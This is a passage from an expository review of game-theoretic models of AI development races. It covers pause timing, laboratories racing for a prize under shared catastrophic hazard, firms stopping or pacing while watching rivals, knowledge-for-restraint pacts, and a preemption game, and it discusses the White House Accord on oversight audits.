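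Bostrom's advice to pause late seems to conflict with Gan's results, in which an early pause is usually better. They differ partly because Bostrom expects a much larger burst of safety progress once AGI exists, and partly because an AGI system in his main model poses no added danger until people launch it. In Gan's model, a powerful system is dangerous as soon as it exists, and keeping it at the same level for another month can add more risk than researchers remove with what they learn in that time.

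Binder's condition gives a rough idea of how dangerous Bostrom's pause could be and still be worthwhile. In the scenario that starts at 50 percent, the first four months would still be worthwhile if keeping AGI in the laboratory added a hazard of about 3 percent a month, but the following year would not be if the added hazard were as much as 1 percent a month. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard is about 18 percent a month by month 17. If unreleased systems are nearly that dangerous, the pause should come before developers build them.

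Like Carlsmith, Bostrom considers that other dangers might grow around the time AGI arrives. Suppose everyone's chance of dying doubled at that point. For a danger today of 20 percent, the best pause in the five-year scenario would shorten from a little over nine months to less than four months. For a danger of 50 percent, it would still be 1.3 years.

People who build AGI quickly because they expect to pause later might find that they cannot pause. Bostrom warns that a pause could exempt military work, move development to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help more.

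He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause, which Carlsmith calls burning the lead, because such a pause needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A lead that short might cover the four months of fastest safety progress in his scenario, but not the year that follows.

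## How much faster do racing developers go than they would under a common rule?

In Gan's takeoff model, a single developer makes a catastrophe less likely by working more slowly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan puts several laboratories into the same takeoff to see how much of that benefit they lose by racing. Each laboratory chooses its speed once, without reacting to the others. When three laboratories race, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their combined profit, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

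### What each laboratory stands to gain

Each of N laboratories decides what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. The laboratories have separate chips and systems, but a catastrophe at any one of them leaves them all with nothing.

If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Gan sets Π at three times B, so with three laboratories the prize's share of everything at stake, w, is one half.

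A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win the prize, but it can still lose because customers can switch to a later model. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^k, where k measures how much being early matters. Gan sets k at 0.075 a month. At that value, a laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are tied.

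A laboratory that arrives at date T and wins with probability p has an expected payoff of

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp),

where H is the total hazard from all laboratories and r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month.

### How much safety a month of delay must buy

Suppose every laboratory slows down enough to finish a month later. The delay lowers total hazard by V, the value of a month. Each laboratory has the same chance of winning as before but loses a fraction r of its payoff by waiting. A common rule should therefore impose the delay if V ≥ r.

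Now suppose that only one laboratory arrives a month later. It produces one Nth of the total hazard, so its delay lowers the total by only V/N, but it still loses r by waiting. If arriving early did not help it win the prize, the laboratory would accept the delay when V/N ≥ r, or V ≥ Nr.

Being early does help, so the laboratory also gives up some of its chance of winning. If three laboratories are level, a month's delay cuts that chance by 1.67 percentage points. With B at 1 and the prize at 3, each laboratory expects 1 + 3/3 = 2 if there is no catastrophe, and the lower chance costs it 0.0167 × 3 = 0.05, or 2.5 percent of that. The general formula for this loss is k(N − 1)w/N. The laboratory therefore accepts the delay only if V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)w/N, which simplifies to

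V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)w.

With Gan's numbers, a month's delay is worthwhile under a common rule if it lowers total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. The threshold rises to 0.75 points if laboratories choose separately but get no reward for being first, and to 8.3 points in the full race. A racing laboratory would therefore refuse a delay that lowered hazard by 30 times the amount needed to justify it for the industry as a whole.

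### The race and the rule

In Gan's main scenario, the value of a month falls as laboratories slow down, so they keep slowing down until that value reaches their threshold. The table includes a hypothetical race in which each laboratory counts all the hazard it causes, not just its own share of the loss.

| | Threshold per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
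|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption, because Gan chose k so that racing laboratories would match the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model shows how strong the contest must be to produce such a race, and how much a common rule would change the outcome. If being early mattered half as much, the same laboratories would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

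At a research share of 0.06 percent, research nearly stops at first. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by month 69, 0.06 percent of a laboratory's computing power is more than all it had at the start.

Governments or companies might not tolerate a delay of more than four years. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, it can lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent. The rule also reflects only the laboratories' interests, leaving out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

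Adding laboratories speeds up the race because each laboratory then has more rivals to take the prize from and accounts for a smaller share of the total hazard. Two laboratories would take about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four would take less than 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. These figures assume that adding laboratories does not change the total hazard at a given speed. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one to five laboratories.

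### When one laboratory slows down alone

If one of the three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A milder cut, to 10 percent, achieves 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

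Holding back leaves the restrained laboratory worse off, and its rivals get most of the benefit. With B at 1 and the prize at 3, Gan's formula gives each laboratory an expected payoff of about 0.48 in the full race. If one holds back to 0.06 percent, its chance of winning drops to about 1 percent and its payoff to about 0.38, while each rival's payoff rises to about 1.01. Under the common rule, each of the three would get about 1.59.

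The rivals slow down a little because each now has a nearly even chance of winning, and so has less to gain from extra speed. This response depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, if one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than three times B, and speed up when it is less. At exactly three times B, which Gan assumes, they do not respond to small changes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result, that rivals follow a laboratory that credibly commits to going slowly, therefore does not hold in every race.

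A voluntary pledge by all three laboratories to go at the common rule's speed would not hold either. At that speed, another month of delay is worth 0.25 points to the industry, far below the 8.3 each laboratory requires, so each would gain by breaking the pledge.

### How much of the risk comes from the prize?

Racing laboratories go too fast for two reasons. They compete for a prize that somebody would win anyway, and each ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

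The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. The share of that drop due to the prize for speed depends on which change comes first. If the prize is removed while each laboratory still ignores the harm to others, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, so the prize accounts for 91 percent of the drop. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard it causes, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the prize then lowers it to 6 percent, so the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the drop.

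The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A month of delay reduces a racing laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, mostly by lowering its odds of winning. The laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that the delay would remove, so it will wait only if the month is worth three times as much, or 8.3 percent. Removing either cause ends this multiplication, and the whole reduction is attributed to the cause removed first. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, but neither order is more correct.

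Gan repeats the calculation for a takeoff that has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. He adjusts k so that the laboratories still spend half their computing power on capability research.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month at racing speed | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Length of takeoff under the common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
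| Research share with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if each laboratory counts all the hazard it causes | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Part due to the prize, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part due to the prize, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The common rule would still slow development a great deal, but it would prevent 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The ranking of the two causes also changes. Removing the prize for speed slows laboratories most at the higher risk, while making each laboratory count all the harm it causes slows them most at the lower risk. The choice between making winning less valuable and making laboratories liable for the damage therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is.

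### Safer technology, faster races

Better safety research makes any given speed less dangerous, but laboratories respond by going faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with less hazard ahead, another month of delay would reduce that chance by less than 8.3 points. The laboratories would therefore raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance would fall only to 66 percent. For the improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

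Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If every laboratory must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the research share rises to 75 percent, which is all that remains. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed.

So safety research still helps in a race, but the laboratories use some of the benefit to go faster. If safety research becomes a quarter less productive, waiting never removes enough hazard to reach the threshold, so the laboratories go as fast as they can rather than slowing down, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89 percent.

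### Publishing everything

Gan finds one other way to slow racing laboratories to the common rule's speed. If each laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead, which removes the prize for speed. Any extra research by one laboratory also brings every laboratory's arrival forward and raises the hazard they all share. Each laboratory therefore faces the same trade-off between time and danger as the whole industry, and its threshold falls to r.

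Real publication would achieve less. A laboratory that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and one that keeps some research secret has a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals could read the findings too. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out harm from people using published findings to build weapons or attack computer systems.

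### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, it followed suggestions from technology executives that AI development should slow down. But the accord has no limit on speed. Each company instead promises four layers of oversight:

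- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the results

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies set for these promises at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

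The accord sets no penalties, although it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might still punish companies that break public promises. But companies have a lot of latitude in how they keep these promises because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, there is no common auditor or single method of testing.

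In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race. A laboratory's threshold depends on the discount rate, the number of laboratories, the size of the prize and the advantage of being early, and audits change none of these. Audits can still lower the risk if they lead laboratories to do more or better safety research, but the laboratories would then use part of the improvement to go faster. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would not slow the race either.

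That conclusion assumes that audits don't affect speed. But the accord also requires companies to fix the problems auditors find, so a strict audit would limit speed if a company had to stop and repair a model before training a stronger one. Each company chooses its own auditor, though, and a company whose auditor was stricter than the others' would suffer most of the harm from the delay, as a laboratory does when it slows down alone.

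Developers that agree to a common rule on speed may break antitrust law, because they would be competitors agreeing to limit research. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### Limits of the model

For some plausible inputs to Gan's scenario, no value of k leads laboratories to race at the assumed speed. This happens if takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. In a nine-month takeoff, every month with a powerful system is so dangerous that a laboratory whose rivals spend half their computing power on capability research would do better to either go as fast as possible or almost stop.

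Laboratories still go faster when they race than they would under a common rule. If k stays at 0.075 and the takeoff lasts nine months, racing laboratories go at the maximum speed and the chance of catastrophe is 77 percent, compared with about 10 percent under the common rule.

Laboratories also go faster than Gan assumed if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the externality are then enough to speed them up even if they gain nothing by being early. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were between 5 and 10 percent, although the risk should be higher in a full-speed takeoff than in general. If safety research is half as productive as he assumed, he finds no equilibrium in which all laboratories choose the same speed.

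The payoffs omit the money laboratories earn from customers during takeoff. Including it could change both the speed of the race and the best common rule. The model also leaves out a foreign competitor, which Gan adds in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

The most restrictive assumption is that each laboratory keeps the same research share from start to finish. A laboratory that could change its speed might start slowly and finish fast, because delay is worth most early in takeoff. A laboratory in this model also cannot find out that a rival has broken a pledge and speed up in response.

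## What changes when developers can see and answer each other's moves?

Letting developers react to each other can change the outcome of a race even if every payoff stays the same.

In the earlier table of fast and slow work, developers A and B each want to match the other when the danger of fast work is 35 percent, so they may both go fast even though both would do better if both went slowly. Now suppose A chooses first, B sees the choice, and A cannot take it back. If A goes slowly, B gets 45 by going slowly and 43 by going fast, so B goes slowly too. A can predict this and therefore goes slowly.

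This does not work when the danger is 20 percent, because B then does better by going fast even if A goes slowly. A can get B to slow down only if A can speed up again when B doesn't.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, while in their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time.

### Stopping for good

Two firms advance a technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent because a firm would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure before it could start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. The danger is a step hazard because it comes only from advancing the frontier, the most advanced technology that either firm has reached. The danger continues if only one firm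 stops, and it ends when both have stopped.

Suppose B has stopped and A, which is level with B, is deciding whether to continue. A little more progress would raise all of A's future profits by some percentage, but it might also cause a catastrophe that destroys them. A should continue as long as the percentage gain in profits exceeds the risk of catastrophe. For example, it should continue if another month would raise profits by 4 percent and carry a 3 percent risk. The discount rate makes no difference, because both percentages apply to the same stream of future profits.

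If the technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, or further progress becomes less profitable, the two rates eventually meet. In equilibrium, the frontier never passes the point where they meet for two equally advanced firms. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by backward induction, working back from the last decision.

Suppose both firms are still advancing when they reach the ceiling. If A stops, B gains nothing by continuing alone, so B stops as soon as it sees that A has. A therefore knows that stopping would end the danger and keep it level with B. If A continued, its best outcome would be for B's technology to stay where it was. Even then A would do worse than by stopping, because the hazard now exceeds the growth in its profits. So A stops, and the same reasoning applies to B and to races with more than two firms.

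The proof requires firms to see each other stop. If each firm had to fix its stopping date in advance, racing forever would be an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival would never stop would lose profits by stopping without removing any of the danger.

The frontier always advances at least as far as it would if one firm had no competition because its rival never left the starting point.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart these limits can be. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at 40 percent a year. When the two firms are level, a firm's own progress raises its profit at 80 percent a year, with 30 percentage points coming from better technology and 50 from taking its rival's customers. If both firms advance together, neither takes the other's customers, so each firm's profit rises at only 30 percent a year. Their formulas then give these results.

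| | Frontier stops after | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for both firms together | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 years | 78% |

In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium for these values, both firms stop at the ceiling. If they couldn't see each other stop, they would race until catastrophe was certain. But a common rule that stopped both after a year would prevent most of the risk that remains when they stop at the ceiling.

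The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If technology that already exists stays dangerous, as it does in Gan's model, stopping avoids only the further increase in hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm should then stop when the proportional growth of its profits falls to

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it is rising, and r is the discount rate. A hazard that is high but steady gives firms no reason to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level even prolongs the race, because firms that will probably lose everything anyway have little left to protect. In the example, this expression never exceeds 0.4, while a level firm's profits grow at 0.8, so the ceiling disappears.

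### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that a random delay passes before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a constant hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Both firms would already like to stop together. If they did, each would be worth 10 times its current annual profit, compared with 1.2 times if they raced forever.

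The next table compares stopping first with waiting, using their formulas. In the last column, the rival has just stopped, but the news has not arrived yet.

| Average delay | Value of stopping first | Value of racing until the news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 3 months | 7.7 | 8.9 |

With an average delay of 15 years, stopping first is worth no more than racing forever. If the delay is longer, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in catastrophe. The critical delay is (λ − a + b)/(ra), where a is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit and b is the effect of its rival's. It is shorter for more impatient firms and less dangerous technologies. With these values of a, b and r, it stays above five years for any hazard at which the firms would want to stop together, so a delay of a few months would not make racing forever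 an equilibrium.

Shorter delays still cause trouble, because each firm wants the other to stop first, a contest economists call a war of attrition. It can last only so long, because a firm that holds out gains only the lead it can build before the news arrives, while both firms lose from every month the race continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news travels fast enough, the frontier passes the ceiling by an expected amount of the same order as the delay.

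Firms may also want to release a product after their rivals do. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that a firm may also wait to learn from its rival's experiments. Waiting for a rival delays deployment in this model, whereas it prolongs the race in the previous one.

### When a rival might never stop

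A visible stop is also less useful if the rival may ignore it. Fudenberg and Koh add a "crazy type" of firm that never stops, and assume each firm knows only the probability that its rival is rational. In the previous example, with an average delay of two years, the possible outcomes fall into three zones.

| Probability that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
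| 9% to 17% | Two rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms may stop together at once, and the chance that they race forever is limited |

In the middle zone, a firm is willing to stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same time, but not to stop first. Above 17 percent, stopping first is worth the risk unless the rival is very likely to keep racing. If each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

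These thresholds are low because racing in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of a matching stop is valuable. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the middle zone disappears, and the firms always race to ruin when the probability is below 38 percent. Trust therefore matters more when the technology is dangerous enough to make stopping together worthwhile, but not extremely dangerous.

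Learning of a rival's moves sooner can make firms less likely to stop racing, unless the delay becomes short enough. Suppose the probability that a rival is rational is about 8 percent. If news of a rival's move takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting to check on the rival would take too long. If the delay is between seven months and 2.3 years, the wait is short enough that each firm would rather have confirmation than stop on trust, so both race forever. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival soon follows. Even instant news does not help if the probability that a rival is rational is below about 5 percent.

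### When firms can speed up again

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit could do this without government intervention.

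Two firms can each choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. A safety threshold marks the most advanced capability that current safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no hazard while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard until the threshold catches up, even if they pause.

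A firm at the threshold can race (go at full speed) or pace (advance only as fast as the threshold does). As before, a is the effect of a firm's own progress on its profit and b is the effect of its rival's. Suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.3 and g, the threshold's speed as a share of full speed, is 0.5. Profits then grow at a − b, or 10 percent a year, if both firms race, and at 5 percent a year if both pace.

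Suppose also that the hazard is the same at every level above the threshold. Racing together then adds (1 − g)(a − b), or 5 percentage points, to annual profit growth. If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, both firms do better racing together than staying at the safe pace. No equilibrium then keeps them at the safe pace forever, because either firm could race and do at least as well as if both raced, whatever its rival did.

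The other cutoff comes from considering a leader whose rival always races. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader races or paces, so the leader weighs only its own progress against the hazard. Racing adds (1 − g)a, or 20 percentage points a year, to the growth rate of its profits. If the hazard is above 20 percent a year, the leader does better to keep to the safe pace while it is ahead, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Between 5 and 20 percent, both are equilibria. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

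The table shows how much of this depends on the firms' ability to respond, by comparing the paper's game with one in which each firm must choose a single speed and keep it. Values are multiples of current annual profit, the discount rate is 30 percent, and both firms start level at the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Race while rival paces | Pace while rival races | Equilibria if firms choose once | Equilibria if firms can respond |
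|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 2.3 | Race | Race |
| 10% | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.0 | Race | Race or pace |
| 30% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 | Race or pace | Pace |

At a hazard of 10 percent, firms that choose once are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. If they can respond to each other, a firm that breaks away from the safe pace gets the payoff of 3.3 from a mutual race, not the 6.7 from racing against a firm that holds back, because its rival speeds up immediately. The rival's threat to speed up is credible because racing is its best response to a firm that races. Restraint is therefore possible in the dynamic model at any hazard between 5 and 20 percent, but not in a one-shot model.

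Between the two cutoffs, however, slowing down pays only if the rival will also hold back later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival that always races ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. If the rival instead plans to pace once it has caught up, the same wait leads to permanent safety.

Firms also stop preferring restraint if they race for too long. Once they have passed the threshold, they must pause until the threshold catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. In the example above, with a hazard of 10 percent, level firms prefer to keep racing once the pause would take more than about a year and a half, which happens after they have raced for about a year and a half. With a hazard of 30 percent, they would accept a pause of up to about 3.2 years.

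Firms that can cooperate do not always choose the safest course. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than a, firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. In the example, this happens at hazards between 5 and 10 percent. Each firm waits while the other takes its risky turn because it expects a turn of its own. An agreement that firms enforce themselves serves their profits, so it may leave the public exposed to risks that a common rule could remove.

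### Why faster safety progress helps

Better safety research led laboratories to go faster in Gan's race, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it favors restraint because it also raises the speed at which firms can advance safely. If that safe speed, g, rises from 0.5 to 0.75, firms that pace give up only a quarter of full speed instead of half. The lower hazard cutoff then falls from 5 to 2.5 percent and the upper one from 20 to 10 percent. As a result, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 4 percent, and racing in all circumstances stops being an equilibrium at 12 percent.

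If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because firms that race get less far ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that this matters less than the reduction in what firms give up by holding back, as long as the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate. Still, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses at almost full speed. Faster safety progress makes an agreement easier to keep, but firms may still fail to reach one.

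In the model, g and the effects on profit never change, so an agreement that works today will always work. Growing computing power could weaken a real agreement.

### How long firms can hide their progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may discover too late that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when the company deploys it, which is also when the profits and danger begin.

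A firm that breaks an agreement can now race unseen throughout the lag. Once its rival responds, both go at full speed, so the rival never catches up. With the same numbers as before, the formula gives the longest lag at which firms can still keep to the safe pace.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 3 months |
| 10% | 18 months |
| 15% | 3 years 10 months |
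| 20% or more | Any |

A hidden lead matters most when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. A six-month lag would prevent an agreement at a hazard of 6 percent, but not at 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. However, racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so developers might still race even if evaluators made restraint possible.

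In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs. Concealment slows innovation in their model because firms cannot build on each other's discoveries. In a dangerous race, slower innovation could be an advantage, but secrecy would also stop rivals from responding to each other.

Openness is valuable in these dynamic models, whereas the static race of Armstrong and colleagues was safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. Stafford and Trager attribute that result to the assumption that teams know exactly what they must do to win. They consider this a poor description of AI, since nobody yet knows what it would take to build the decisive system. They also note that a static model leaves out the main benefit of information, which is that it lets developers base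 their own restraint on what others do.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Developers can offer each other knowledge as well as restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager examine a pact in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the lagging state gives up its own research.

In their model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI through research, which succeeds at random. Each new discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, which brings a lasting gain to the state that reaches it first and a lasting loss to the other. Ordinary discoveries are also useful, but research by either state can cause accidents that harm both.

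Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. The pact excludes the last discovery, transformative AI itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing. The leader benefits because it is certain to win, and the laggard because it receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

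Whether the states keep to the pact depends on how many discoveries the laggard is behind. In one example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. A laggard that is only one discovery behind prefers to race, because it could easily overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. The pact works only when the gap is exactly two. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

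Higher stakes can help the pact hold. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad in the same example, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader doesn't fear a race enough to share anything. But if ordinary discoveries are worth little, the states can avoid a race whenever the laggard is far enough behind. The laggard may then give up even if the leader shares nothing.

Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, so its threat to resume the race weakens. At some point the leader can stop paying without causing a race. Anticipating this, the laggard would go back to research just before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and the agreement unravels back to the start. The same backward induction that made firms stop in *Racing to Ruin* destroys the agreement here. Sharing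 knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the gap the same, so the laggard's threat doesn't weaken. A static model could compare the value of a payment with the value of racing, but it could not show that a payment both sides want today will fail because of what happens later.

The pact can survive some cheating. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still choose not to when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing them. The schedule may break down by accident, because the laggard cannot tell a leader that has been unlucky in its research from one that is breaking the deal.

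The pact does little to delay transformative AI, because the leader continues its research at full speed. It reduces accidents along the way and ends the contest to be first. The model includes no danger from transformative AI itself, so it cannot show whether a leader would use a secure position to slow down.

Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty that restricted only the spread of weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, and the final text also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations, because several states were close enough to a bomb to demand something in return, but not so close that they would refuse the deal.

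The treaty is only partial evidence for the pact. Alliances with nuclear powers also gave states a reason not to build their own weapons. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States saw the treaty as a promise of assistance. Some studies have found that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely. In the model, the leader shares only knowledge it has already found not to produce transformative AI. The nuclear powers, by contrast, had already built the bomb, so the knowledge they shared could bring other states closer to it.

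## When does a model with time in it still favour speed?

Some dynamic models favour speed for simple reasons. An impatient developer hurries if waiting would not make the technology safer, and the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race when the hazard is low, even though they can respond to each other. Other models favour speed even when the technology is very dangerous and more time would make it safer.

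### When the cost of a catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyzes a preemption game, in which each player chooses when to act and gains by acting before the other. Two states can deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the technology is safe and yields a value V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

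leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π],

however large D is. Suppose that V is 100, I is 10, π is 60 percent and the follower gets nothing. If D is 200, leading is worth −30 and following −80. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −350 and −400. The advantage of leading is 50 in both cases.

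A state that compared deployment with a world in which nobody deployed would deploy only if V were at least [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which is 150 when D is 200. Competition lowers this threshold to 17. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the upper threshold but not the lower one.

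Tan concludes that a serious accident would not slow the race just by convincing everyone that D is large. It might even speed the race up. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, going first gains it an extra 0.1 × D, so the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is a penalty for unsafe deployment, which would have to be 2D to make the leader count both states' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money for a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need to receive 47 percent of it for the leader to wait until deployment was good for the two states together.

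### What if waiting lowers the danger?

Tan's game includes learning, since π rises with time spent on safety research. But both payoffs use the value of π on the same date, so the comparison assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys at once. This assumption matters, as Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence shows. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

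Now suppose both states can wait a year, during which π rises from 60 to 75 percent. They then deploy together, and each has an even chance of being first and paying the cost. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (75 − 10) − 0.25D to each state.

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Deploy first now | Rival deploys first now | Both wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −40 | 7.5 |
| 200 | −30 | −80 | −17.5 |
| 1,000 | −350 | −400 | −217.5 |

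The harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out. If a state expects its rival to wait, it should also wait once D exceeds about 117. If it expects its rival to deploy now, it should still try to be first, so both racing and waiting can be equilibria.

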